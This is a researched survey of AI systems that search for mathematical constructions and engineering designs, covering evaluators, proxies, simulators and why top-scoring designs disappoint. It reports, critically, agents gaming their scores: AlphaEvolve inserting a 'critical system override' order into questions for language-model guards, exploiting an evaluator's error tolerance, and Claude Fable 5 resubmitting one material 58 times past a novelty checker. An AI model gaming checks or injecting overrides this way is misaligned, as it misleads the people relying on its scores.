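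Sometimes it is easier to allow only objects that a finite check covers completely. For example, a piecewise constant distribution with n heights is non-negative if all n heights are. The density of the sum is then piecewise linear, so it peaks at a corner, and the formula at the start of this section checks every corner.

Functions that just touch zero are difficult for both methods, because any overestimate of the error leads to a rejection. Good constructions are often at the exact limit of their constraints in the same way, so many evaluators allow a small tolerance, which can itself become a loophole. A popular test problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *EvoDuet* (2026) reports a score of 2.635983, which matches the best known packing, from a program that shrinks the circles until they strictly satisfy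 every constraint. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a record of 2.635999 from an evaluator that allows errors of up to 10⁻⁶.

The tolerance, ε, can account for this record. If you shrink every radius by ε/2, any packing that the evaluator accepts becomes a strict packing in a square of side 1 + ε. The tolerance can therefore raise the best possible score by 26 × ε/2 from the radii and about 2.636 × ε from the larger square. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the total is 0.0000156, which equals the difference between the two scores up to rounding. Xin and colleagues state the tolerance and compare their score with an earlier one under the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but they may not have found a better packing. Their agent couldn't read or change the evaluator, but an agent can use the tolerance without doing either. On a similar problem, the written advice that *SpecEvo* (2026)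 gives its model includes the tolerance in the rule against overlaps.

This leak is easy to fix. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found a packing with the same tolerance, then made it exact by reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸. A strict check may be too slow to run on every candidate, but it only has to run on the winner. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of their best sofa at 1.84 and can guarantee 1.81. Both figures are higher than the volume of earlier candidates, which was about 1.77.

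An evaluator that contains a language model is harder to secure. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for three guards in a logic puzzle, each played by a cheap language model. It found a strategy that should have won $110 every time but averaged $83 because the guards made logical errors. It eventually reached $110 by announcing a "critical system override" in a question and ordering the guard to tell the truth.

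### What a record leaves open

A valid construction proves that a score is achievable but doesn't rule out a better one. In 11 dimensions, the kissing number could be anything from 593 to 868. Lowering the upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement, which AlphaEvolve's search doesn't produce.

Sometimes another method shows how close a record was to the best possible result. One task was to write 300!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 300, as a product of 300 factors while keeping the smallest factor as large as possible. An existing program achieved 88 and AlphaEvolve achieved 89. Integer programming, which can prove that no better solution exists, later showed that the maximum is 90.

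A record at one size may also be weak evidence about larger sizes. In a problem about sets with few distinct sums and products, AlphaEvolve's examples slightly beat the expected growth rate of N³ᐟ², where N is the size of the set. Georgiev and colleagues traced the advantage to features that help only when N is fairly small, and concluded that it didn't reflect the growth rate for large N.

### From a construction to a Lean proof

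Showing that a pattern holds at every size requires a proof, and in one case AI systems did all the steps. The problem was to make a Kakeya set, which contains a complete line in every direction, as small as possible. The set lies in a grid with p points along each axis, where p is a prime number and the arithmetic wraps around at the edges.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored its programs on many primes. In three dimensions, one program produced a set of size

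$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. That is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 697 of 2,197 for p = 13. They gave the program to Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, which worked out a formula for the size and wrote an informal proof. The formula agreed with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof then turned the proof into Lean, so the result no longer depended on which primes anyone had tested.

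The automation stopped at four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a good construction there too, but Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave the size only approximately, so there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand, as they did the five-dimensional proof. Even in three dimensions, the last step worked only because Mathlib already contained everything the proof needed. Lean agents have since formalized much longer proofs, so they may well be able to handle the four-dimensional case now.

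The mathematical gains were modest because the new sets match the leading terms of earlier constructions and improve only the lower-order terms. The method also helped people find new results. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve's first construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse, but a person simplified it into a better one.

### Training on the score during the search

AlphaEvolve does not update its language models' weights during a search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) instead train the model on the problem's score while it searches. The second paper's method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 rounds. In each round, the model makes 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, with each group starting from one earlier solution. TTT-Discover then uses the scores to update the model's weights. A run costs about $500.

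Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the single best object matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the training weight

$$\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\mathrm{mean}(e^{\beta r})} - 1$$

apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. A larger β concentrates the training on the best attempts. The next table compares this with the group-relative formula for a group of four attempts, with β = 20.

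| Reward | Group-relative weight | TTT-Discover weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.49 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +0.49 | −0.57 |
| 1.0 | +0.74 | +2.15 |

The group-relative formula mostly trains the model to avoid the failure, and it rewards the two mediocre attempts almost as much as the best one, while TTT-Discover reinforces only the best attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during the run because improvements get smaller as the search goes on.

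With an open model, gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on the peak of the sum and on minimum overlap. It scored lower on a second autocorrelation problem (0.959 against 0.961, where higher is better) and matched the best known circle packings. Part of its success on minimum overlap came from the model and the number of attempts. The best of 25,600 independent attempts, with no training, scored 0.380906, already better than AlphaEvolve.

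Later systems did better still without changing the model's weights. EurekAgent uses an ordinary coding agent that keeps its earlier solutions and scores in files, and its three mathematical results cost less than $17 each on average. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory. Every few steps, the model records what made programs fail and which ideas improved a score, and later prompts include these notes. The memory beat training on all five problems tested, and it used 83% to 85% less computation on the three where computation was measured.

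| System | Trains during the search | Peak of the sum | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result before AlphaEvolve | – | 1.510 | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | no | 1.50317 | 0.380924 |
| TTT-Discover | yes | 1.502863 | 0.380876 |
| EurekAgent | no | 1.502861 | 0.380870 |
| Written memory | no | 1.502745 | 0.380862 |

Training does seem to help. When Liu and colleagues ran TTT-Discover's search with gpt-oss-120b but without training or memory, it reached only 1.505966 and 0.380945. It is less clear that memory is better than training, because they took the training scores from the original papers and the differences are small. With a smaller model, using both methods together gave a worse result on one problem than using neither, so luck probably plays a part. Training may also help with new problems in a way that notes on one problem do not, since ThetaEvolve's trained models improved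 faster on problems they had not trained on.

The choice between training and memory matters less than it may appear from the table. All these systems together have closed about 3% of the gap to the proven limits of 1.28 and 0.379005 on each problem. Better constructions may close some of the rest, but nobody knows how much, because the true values could lie just below the current records.

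## Turning a design brief into a score

In the mathematical problems above, the number to improve was part of the problem. A request for a physical thing, which engineers call a brief, seldom comes with one. Before an agent can optimize anything, somebody has to decide what it may change (the design variables), which limits every acceptable design must respect (the hard constraints), what should be as low or as high as possible (the objectives), and how to compute all this for a given candidate. With a single objective, the result has the form

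$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x) \le c_i^{*} \ \text{ for every } i$$

where x is the list of design variables, f is the objective, and each quantity cᵢ has a limit cᵢ*.

### A one-metre beam

Suppose the brief asks for an aluminium beam, 1 m long, with one end fixed to a wall. When a load of 100 N (about the weight of 10 kg) hangs from the free end, that end may sink by at most 5 mm. The beam should be as light as possible. If it is a solid bar with a rectangular cross-section, the design variables are its width b and its height h. The free end sinks by

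$$\delta = \frac{4FL^3}{E\,b\,h^3}$$

where F is the load, L is the length and E is the stiffness of aluminium, about 70 billion pascals. Setting δ to 5 mm fixes the width for any given height. Multiplying the volume by aluminium's density then gives a mass of about 0.0031/h² kg, with h in metres.

Taller beams are therefore lighter. A beam 5 cm high is 9 mm wide and weighs 1.2 kg, while one 50 cm high weighs 12 g. An optimizer would make it taller still, because the formula has no minimum. But the 50 cm beam is 9 micrometres wide, thinner than kitchen foil. Nobody could make it, and it would buckle sideways under almost any load.

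Requiring a thickness of at least 2 mm is not enough. The lightest beam is then 8.3 cm high and weighs 0.45 kg, but according to the standard formula for thin strips, it would twist and buckle sideways at about 19 N. The buckling limit has to be a constraint too, preferably with a safety margin.

| Constraint added to the 5 mm limit | Height | Thickness | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a 50 cm example) | 50 cm | 0.009 mm | 0.012 kg |
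| At least 2 mm thick | 8.3 cm | 2.0 mm | 0.45 kg |
| No buckling below 100 N | 6.7 cm | 3.7 mm | 0.68 kg |
| No buckling below 200 N | 6.2 cm | 4.8 mm | 0.81 kg |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the early rows are useless because the brief left out conditions that any engineer would take for granted. Such omissions are common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and unstated constraints are one of its main themes.

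The choice of variables also matters. A tube 6 cm across with walls 1.2 mm thick also meets the 5 mm limit and weighs only 0.60 kg, but an agent that can change only b and h will never propose it. The formula also ignores the beam's own weight, which makes the 5 cm beam sag by another 0.2 mm.

### Weights, limits and trade-offs

Most devices have several objectives, and improving one often worsens another. Bindel, Landreman and Padidar (2023), in *Understanding Trade-offs in Stellarator Design with Multi-objective Optimization*, compare ways of handling this. The most familiar is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

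$$\min_x \sum_i \alpha_i F_i(x)$$

The weights αᵢ are exchange rates. If a kilogram of mass and a millimetre of bending both count as 1, the agent will add a kilogram whenever that removes more than a millimetre of bending. Few engineers could give such a rate in advance.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose there are three possible designs for a part:

| Design | Mass | Bending | Sum with equal weights |
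|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | 9 mm | 10 |
| B | 5.5 kg | 5.5 mm | 11 |
| C | 9 kg | 1 mm | 10 |

B loses with equal weights, and it loses with any other weights too, because giving more weight to mass helps A and giving more weight to bending helps C. But neither A nor C is better than B on both mass and bending, and B may be the design the customer wants. Bindel and colleagues add that evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced designs, so trying many weights can still leave large gaps between the designs.

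Instead, they recommend optimizing one objective and setting limits on the others. Asking for the lightest part that bends by at most 6 mm selects B. Limits are also easier to choose than weights, because engineers usually know a sensible range. But the resulting design doesn't show how much mass a looser limit would save. For a beam 5 cm high, the required mass is inversely proportional to the permitted bending, so relaxing the limit from 5 mm to 6 mm would save a sixth of the mass, or about 200 g. If the customer chose 5 mm only because it was a round number, they would probably want to know about this saving.

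One can also postpone the choice by computing the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here the front consists of A, B and C. It shows the trade-off before anyone sets a weight or a limit, but somebody still has to pick a design. It also covers only the listed objectives, so it would be the same even if B were brittle.

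### From a quick estimate to a working device

Evaluating the beam takes a single formula. Most devices need a series of tests, each usually slower, more expensive and closer to reality than the last. The first uses a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation. Next come the simulator, the laboratory and finally use in the field. An agent can run many of the early tests and use the results to choose the few designs that deserve later ones.

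In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could set about 1,650 values that defined the stent's shape. Its objective was to reduce the strain in the bends of the mesh, with limits on the stent's inner width, how much it shortened as it expanded and how much metal it used. The agent could check whether a design was buildable without using up a simulation. It could run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and each took about two hours.

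The agent submitted up to three designs at a time. It used the early simulations to compare different concepts and the later ones for small corrections. The agent reduced the strain by 32%, compared with about 10% for a commercial shape optimizer with the same budget.

The next test was a more detailed simulation that also modeled crimping of the stent and damage to the metal. Each run took 17 to 39 hours, which could be longer than the whole search. The team ran it on an earlier design by the agent. That design's strain was 25% lower than the original's in the quicker simulation and 14% lower in the detailed one.

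In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design small robots that cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and ropes. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, and people built 135 of the robots by hand in about 240 hours. None of the first 15 robots that passed in simulation could cross the real course.

The team then let an agent correct the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failures. With the corrected simulator, 73% of the robots that passed at the two easier levels also crossed the real course. This rose to 93% after the agents saw videos of the remaining failures and redesigned those robots. Spending some of the laboratory budget on the simulator was worthwhile because every later design benefited.

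Field tests are the slowest, and a design may get only one. NASA's Space Technology 5 antenna flew about three years after the paper on its first version appeared.

### Valid files and working designs

*SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) tests how well language models produce designs that meet targets in simulation. Released in March 2026, it has 520 tasks in 14 domains, including drug dosing, optical coatings, alloys and heat exchangers. Half the tasks ask for a new design and half ask the model to modify an existing one. The model receives the goal in ordinary language and returns a design as a structured file. A program checks the file, simulates the design and compares the results with the targets. The easiest tasks have one target and a tolerance of 30%, while the hardest have several targets and a tolerance of 15%.

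In a simplified dosing task, the target is a peak of 10 mg of a drug per litre. If the drug spreads through 40 litres and the body absorbs it at once, the right dose is 400 mg. A file that specifies 800 mg is just as valid, but that dose would produce twice the target peak. If there is also a target for the lowest level between doses, the model also has to choose the right interval between them.

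The best model on a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 29% of the time on new designs in the ten domains where all seven models could compete. In most domains, far more of the models' files were readable than successful, so failures usually came from the science rather than the file format. Similarly, *EngiWorld* (2026) points out that a part modeled in engineering software can look correct but be unusable because its surfaces don't fit together properly.

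The models did much better when they could see the simulator's results and revise their designs.

| Model | Single attempt | Three runs of up to 5 rounds | One run of up to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 57.3% | 60.5% |

The table exaggerates the value of feedback. The first column is an average over single attempts, but in the others, a task counts as solved if any of up to 15 or 20 designs succeeded. Some of the gain comes from having more tries. Giving the models the same number of tries without feedback would separate the two effects. The models are almost a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

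The meaning of a success depends on the simulator. Simulators for optical coatings and quantum circuits solve the exact equations, while those for chemical reactors solve a simplified model. In one group of drug tasks, the simulator estimates properties such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, so a success there is very little evidence that the molecule would help a patient.

### Training on the simulator's results

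The program that judges designs can also compute a training reward. van Dijk and Vrkic define the reward for a design a and a goal g as

$$r = -d(F(a), g) + \text{bonuses}$$

where F(a) is the simulated result, d measures its distance from the goal, and the optional bonuses favour valid and simple designs. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first on examples that had scored well in the simulator and then by reinforcement learning, using the group-relative formula.

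In the task of modifying a drug molecule, a design scored 1 point for each target it met and 5 more if it met them all. This avoids the main problem with proof checkers, which is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose four designs all fail, but they meet 0, 1, 1 and 2 of three targets. The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives weights of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training can then favour the design that met two targets.

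As with unfinished proofs, partial credit can train a model to be too cautious. With three targets, a policy that always meets two earns 2 points. A riskier policy that meets either all three or none earns 8 points when it succeeds, including the 5-point bonus, so it scores higher on average if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. Without the bonus, it would have to succeed more than 67% of the time.

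| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying a drug molecule | 30% | 41% |
| Choosing a dosing schedule | 24% | 36% |
| Modifying a molecule to bind to a protein | 42% | 59% |

These are solid gains for a small model. On the first task, it roughly matched the best large model, which scored 40%. It still trailed the best large models on the other two tasks, and it solved none of the hardest binding tasks. The first two results come from steps 700 and 600 of 800-step runs, so they may slightly overstate the gains if the team picked the best point in each run.

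The trained model produces a design without calling the simulator. That makes training worthwhile when people have many similar goals and a fast simulator. For a single stent with two-hour simulations, searching for one good design makes more sense.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational-wave detector uses laser light to measure tiny distortions of space between mirrors kilometres apart. Physicists understand the optics well, and an open-source simulator called Finesse computes the weakest signal a given detector layout can detect at each frequency. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used Finesse to search for new layouts.

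Layouts differ in which parts they contain and how these connect, so small adjustments can't normally turn one layout into another. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by using a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets almost all the light through has almost no effect, so the search can add or remove parts by gradually changing these numbers.

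Some constraints are simple ranges. No light path can exceed 4 km, for example, and each optical element must lose at least 5 millionths of the light. Other limits, such as the light power hitting each mirror, depend on the whole design, so the score includes penalties for exceeding them. A later paper from the same group, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, writes the score as

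$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log S(f_k) + \text{penalties}$$

where S(f) is the weakest detectable signal at frequency f, and lower scores are better. This is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the choice of frequencies decides what the detector will be good at. Krenn and colleagues ran separate searches for different sources, such as supernovae and merging black holes, and got different layouts.

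They found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after they re-optimized Voyager's settings for each source. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect these signals from 4.1 times as far away, covering about 69 times the volume of space and recording about 69 times as many events. All these figures come from simulations.

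Knowing the physics didn't guarantee a reliable score. When the search tested fewer than 100 frequencies, it found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at those frequencies. Agents exploit mathematical evaluators the same way when the evaluators check a function at only a few points. The score also left out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirror coatings. Some of the simplified designs had far too much of it because they relied on very short gaps between mirrors. As with the foil-thin beam, the formulas were right but a constraint was missing, so Krenn and colleagues raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimized again.

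More constraints will probably follow. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists effects that the score still omits, including noise from the systems that suspend and align the mirrors. It also notes that some parts would have to match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%.

The original search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, mostly because Finesse is slow. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate it, starting with a million random designs. In each round, the network guided 200,000 searches of 16,384 steps, or about 3.3 billion evaluations. Finesse then checked about a million of the resulting designs, and the network trained on the results. On a three-by-three grid, searching with the network reached a given sensitivity in about 3.4 hours instead of 32. On a single-cell grid it saved only 16 minutes out of 70, so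 the network is most useful for large designs.

Another solution is to rewrite the simulator to also compute how the score responds to a small change in each variable, as in *ADAPT for Science* (2026). This doesn't work for discrete choices such as materials, so *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) combines it with reinforcement learning.

### Stellarators

Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever there is a huge space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Stellarators are fusion devices that use external magnetic coils to confine hot plasma in a twisted ring. They have a huge space of designs, but such a simulator and objective are harder to get. Designers usually choose the shape of the plasma first, then look for coils that can produce it.

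Cadena, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *ConStellaration*, turned the first of these steps into a set of benchmark problems. In their dataset, 80 numbers describe the shape of the plasma's surface. The hardest problem has two objectives and several constraints, most of which are proxies:

| What designers want | What the program computes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Coils that are easy to build | How gradually the magnetic field changes at the plasma's surface | Objective |
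| A compact device | Aspect ratio, the radius of the ring divided by the radius of its tube | Objective |
| Fast particles that stay in the plasma | Distance from an ideal pattern of field strength | Constraint |
| A stable plasma | A property of the magnetic field without plasma pressure | Constraint |
| Little heat loss from turbulence | A geometric measure of how tightly the field is squeezed | Constraint |

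Coils are on the list for good reason, since manufacturing difficulties helped to sink an earlier American stellarator, NCSX.

Along the Pareto front, more compact designs had more complex coils. The coil score, where higher means simpler coils, fell from 11.1 at an aspect ratio of 11.9 to 5.6 at a ratio of 7.9. The team also tried for a ratio of 6, but the resulting design broke one of the limits by about 10%. Each of these points took 15 to 24 hours to compute on a machine with 96 processors.

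A similar single-objective problem shows why the constraints have to be strict. One standard optimizer produced a design with a coil score of 14.4, compared with 8.6 for the best acceptable design. But its design exceeded a limit by about 200%, and the accurate simulation failed altogether. The benchmark gives such designs a score of zero, however simple their coils.

A finished design that fails should score zero, but that score doesn't help a search find a better design. *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (Zhang, Meng and Xu, 2026) therefore uses a weighted score to rank designs and a separate list of limits to decide which ones to accept. Its agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, chooses a starting design and the settings for a conventional optimizer, which then changes the shape. Intermediate designs may break a limit if the agent can repair them later. In one long run, the agent continued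 from a design that had a better magnetic field but a surface that curved slightly too sharply. In the next round, it brought the curvature back within the limit and kept the better field.

The agent's instructions also divide the budget into phases. Early rounds may include one small exploratory test, while in the last rounds every candidate must be a possible final design. Of 23 starting designs, 5 met all the limits, and after eight rounds 19 did. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a simple fixed schedule, so it isn't clear how much the language model contributed.

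The sharpest curvature of the surface fell from a median of 62.6 per metre to 33.0, just under the limit of 33.2. Optimizers often stop just inside a limit like this because going further would worsen another objective. The limit's exact value then largely determines the design, so it needs as much thought as the objectives.

An accepted plasma shape still needs coils that can withstand large magnetic forces. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization* (2026) makes this requirement part of the search by computing the mechanical stress in the coils while optimizing them.

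## Why the best-scoring designs disappoint when built

The redesigned stent lost almost half its improvement when a more detailed simulation replaced the quick one. Designs often lose some of their predicted improvement this way, even without a bug or a forgotten constraint, because picking the highest score favours designs whose scores happen to be too high as well as designs that are good.

### How much of a winning score is luck

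Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error:

$$S = Q + \varepsilon$$

Let Q and ε be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of 10 scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2.

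Q and ε have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way. If all we know is that they add up to s, each must therefore average s/2. So the best of 10 candidates has a true quality of only about 1.1. When the variances differ, the rule is

$$\mathrm{mean}(Q \mid S = s) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s$$

and if the errors have four times the variance of the quality, only a fifth of the winner's lead is real.

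| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the search covers more candidates, the winner's true quality keeps rising, but the gap between its predicted and true quality grows from 1.1 to 2.7. The search is also inefficient, because using this score to pick the best of 1,000 candidates gives about the same quality as using a perfectly accurate score to pick the best of 56.

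### When more searching gives a worse design

Normally distributed errors are rarely huge, which is why the results in the table look fairly benign. Results are worse when the errors have heavier tails than the quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extremely good designs. Suppose a simulator is exactly right except for a fault that adds 10 to the score of one candidate in 1,000. A search over 100 candidates usually includes no faulty scores, and its winner has an average quality of 2.3. A search over 10,000 candidates includes about ten, and one of those ten nearly always wins, so the winner's average quality drops to about 1.5 despite 100 times as much work.

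Surrogate models produce errors of this kind when a search goes outside the range of their training data. Suppose the true quality of a part is 10x − x², where x is its thickness, and the training data cover thicknesses from 0 to 4. The best straight line through these data is 6x + 2.67, which is never off by more than 2.67 in that range. If the agent may choose any thickness up to 10, it will choose 10, where the predicted quality is about 63 but the true quality is 0. The best part has a thickness of 5 and a quality of 25.

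Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting and made fireballs fade as they formed. Moving that way does not have these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a player tends to reach situations unlike those in the training data, where the imitation is wrong.

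Hand-written simulators also have errors that agents can exploit. In a game of hide-and-seek with simulated physics, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. Anyone watching the game can see that something is wrong, but a similar error in a stress calculation would be harder to notice because it would appear only as a good result.

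### Designed proteins

Many drugs are proteins that bind to one particular target in the body. Programs such as AlphaFold can predict the shape that two proteins form together and estimate how reliable the prediction is. Designers use this confidence estimate as a proxy for binding, although it measures certainty about the shape. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) describes such scores as standard measures of a binder's quality and notes that they can also serve as rewards during a search.

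In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran campaigns of 24 to 48 hours to design protein binders and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made the designs and tested whether they bound their targets. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound.

Shanehsazzadeh tested the confidence scores by ranking each target's designs by confidence and computing the average precision. This means going down the list, calculating at each binder the share of designs so far that bind, and averaging those shares. A random order gives roughly the target's hit rate, which averaged 0.31. Ranking by confidence gave 0.52, so the scores were useful but imperfect for identifying binders.

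The confidence scores were much worse at predicting that a whole campaign would fail. For one target, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose, none of the 90 designs worked. Their median confidence was about 0.7, only slightly below the 0.72 for a growth factor where 54 of 90 designs bound. Among the designs that bound, higher confidence was only weakly related to tighter binding.

The 0.52 understates how useful the scores are for an unfiltered pool, because Claude had already used the same predictors to choose which designs to deliver. In the normal example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.3 within the top 1%. After a search has selected strongly for high scores, the remaining differences in score are mostly error.

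Some scores predict experimental success better than others. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested designs, found that a newer confidence score for the surface where two proteins meet had 1.4 times the average precision of a common older one.

In *Confident and Wrong*, LoPrete and Jeremić (2026) report a far worse result for a different task, binding the metal terbium. They changed the metal-binding parts of a natural protein in several ways. A conventional workflow generated about 10,000 proteins and kept 93, partly based on structural confidence. This group had the highest confidence scores, but only 16.7% of its scored designs bound terbium. The designs from the company's own model, which was trained on binding measurements for about 2,500 proteins, had the lowest confidence scores, and 83.3% of the scored designs bound terbium.

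That comparison is somewhat unfair to confidence scores, because the groups came from different generators and only the company's model had learned from measurements, many of them on variants of the same protein. A better test is whether confidence separates binders from non-binders within a group. No confidence measure did this consistently across the three groups tested. One combined score did well in one group and was close to chance in the others. The trained model's predictions had at least a 79% chance of ranking a random binder above a random non-binder in every group.

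The result shows that a proxy can work for one kind of binding and fail for another. It doesn't contradict Shanehsazzadeh's result, because metal ions are an unusual target for software built mainly around proteins and small molecules.

### New materials

The usual computed test for a new crystal is stability. A program calculates the crystal's energy and compares it with the lowest energy that the same atoms could have in any mixture of other compounds. Crystals at or near this limit count as stable. *Matbench Discovery*, a benchmark for models that predict these energies, points out that most candidates lie close to the limit, so even an accurate model can misclassify many of them.

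Even a correct energy doesn't show that a material can be made, because the calculation normally describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists use hot furnaces and can make only what forms there. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) gives silica as an example. One large database lists 21 forms of it within 0.01 electronvolts of the limit, but cristobalite, the second most common form, isn't among them.

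Prein and colleagues measured how well stability predicts whether chemists have made a compound. Chemists had made about 28% of the compounds in the data and 53% of those that passed a typical stability test. Chemists may never have tried to make some of the rest of the stable ones, so 53% is a low estimate of the share that can be made. The share already made rose to 76% among compounds selected by a model that Prein and colleagues trained on both chemical composition and crystal structure.

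They then used this model to choose from 4.4 million computed structures and tried to make 24 of the most promising. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and 7 of the other 16 (44%) were the intended compound, or 29% of all attempts. The drop from 76% is to be expected when selection becomes much harsher, although a single failed recipe doesn't prove that a compound is impossible to make.

Their earlier attempts show the selection effect more plainly, because each search picked out candidates that its model had scored wrongly. A model that used only composition selected nine candidates, and none worked. Most were unrealistic versions of familiar compounds, which the model couldn't filter out because it had no information about structure. A model that used only structure avoided these but tended to select compounds with unrealistic chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇.

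AI agents run into the same gap. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test by the company Discovered Materials, seven language models searched for insulators that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. They found more than 500 materials that passed the computed tests. The models also had to say how to make each one, but an AI grader using experts' criteria judged only one recipe plausible. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same repeating crystal, and the novelty checker accepted them as new.

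### The A-Lab dispute

Making a designed material in the lab is not a conclusive test if software also identifies the product. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, identifies the products from their X-ray patterns and adjusts the recipe if necessary. They reported that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 computed targets in 17 days.

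In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new. They considered most misidentified, and thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations had predicted ordered versions, with each element in its own place. If two elements have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not reveal which version is in the sample. Leeman and colleagues also judged that automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

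Robert Palgrave, one of these critics, had already posted a first analysis on X. In December 2023 Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, responded with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team later re-analysed the patterns by hand. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. The team removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

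In the correction, the team largely concedes the point about novelty, but not that most of the products were misidentified. Reviewers did examine the new analysis. Even by the team's own count, though, an automated check that seemed conclusive was another proxy. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, also presents known disordered compounds as new.

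### Chip floorplans

A floorplan fixes where the large blocks of a computer chip, mostly memory, go on the silicon. Its effect on speed and power becomes clear only after other software has placed millions of smaller parts and routed the wires, which can take many hours. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, therefore trained an agent with a cheap proxy:

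$$r = -\,\text{wire length} - \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} - \gamma \cdot \text{density}$$

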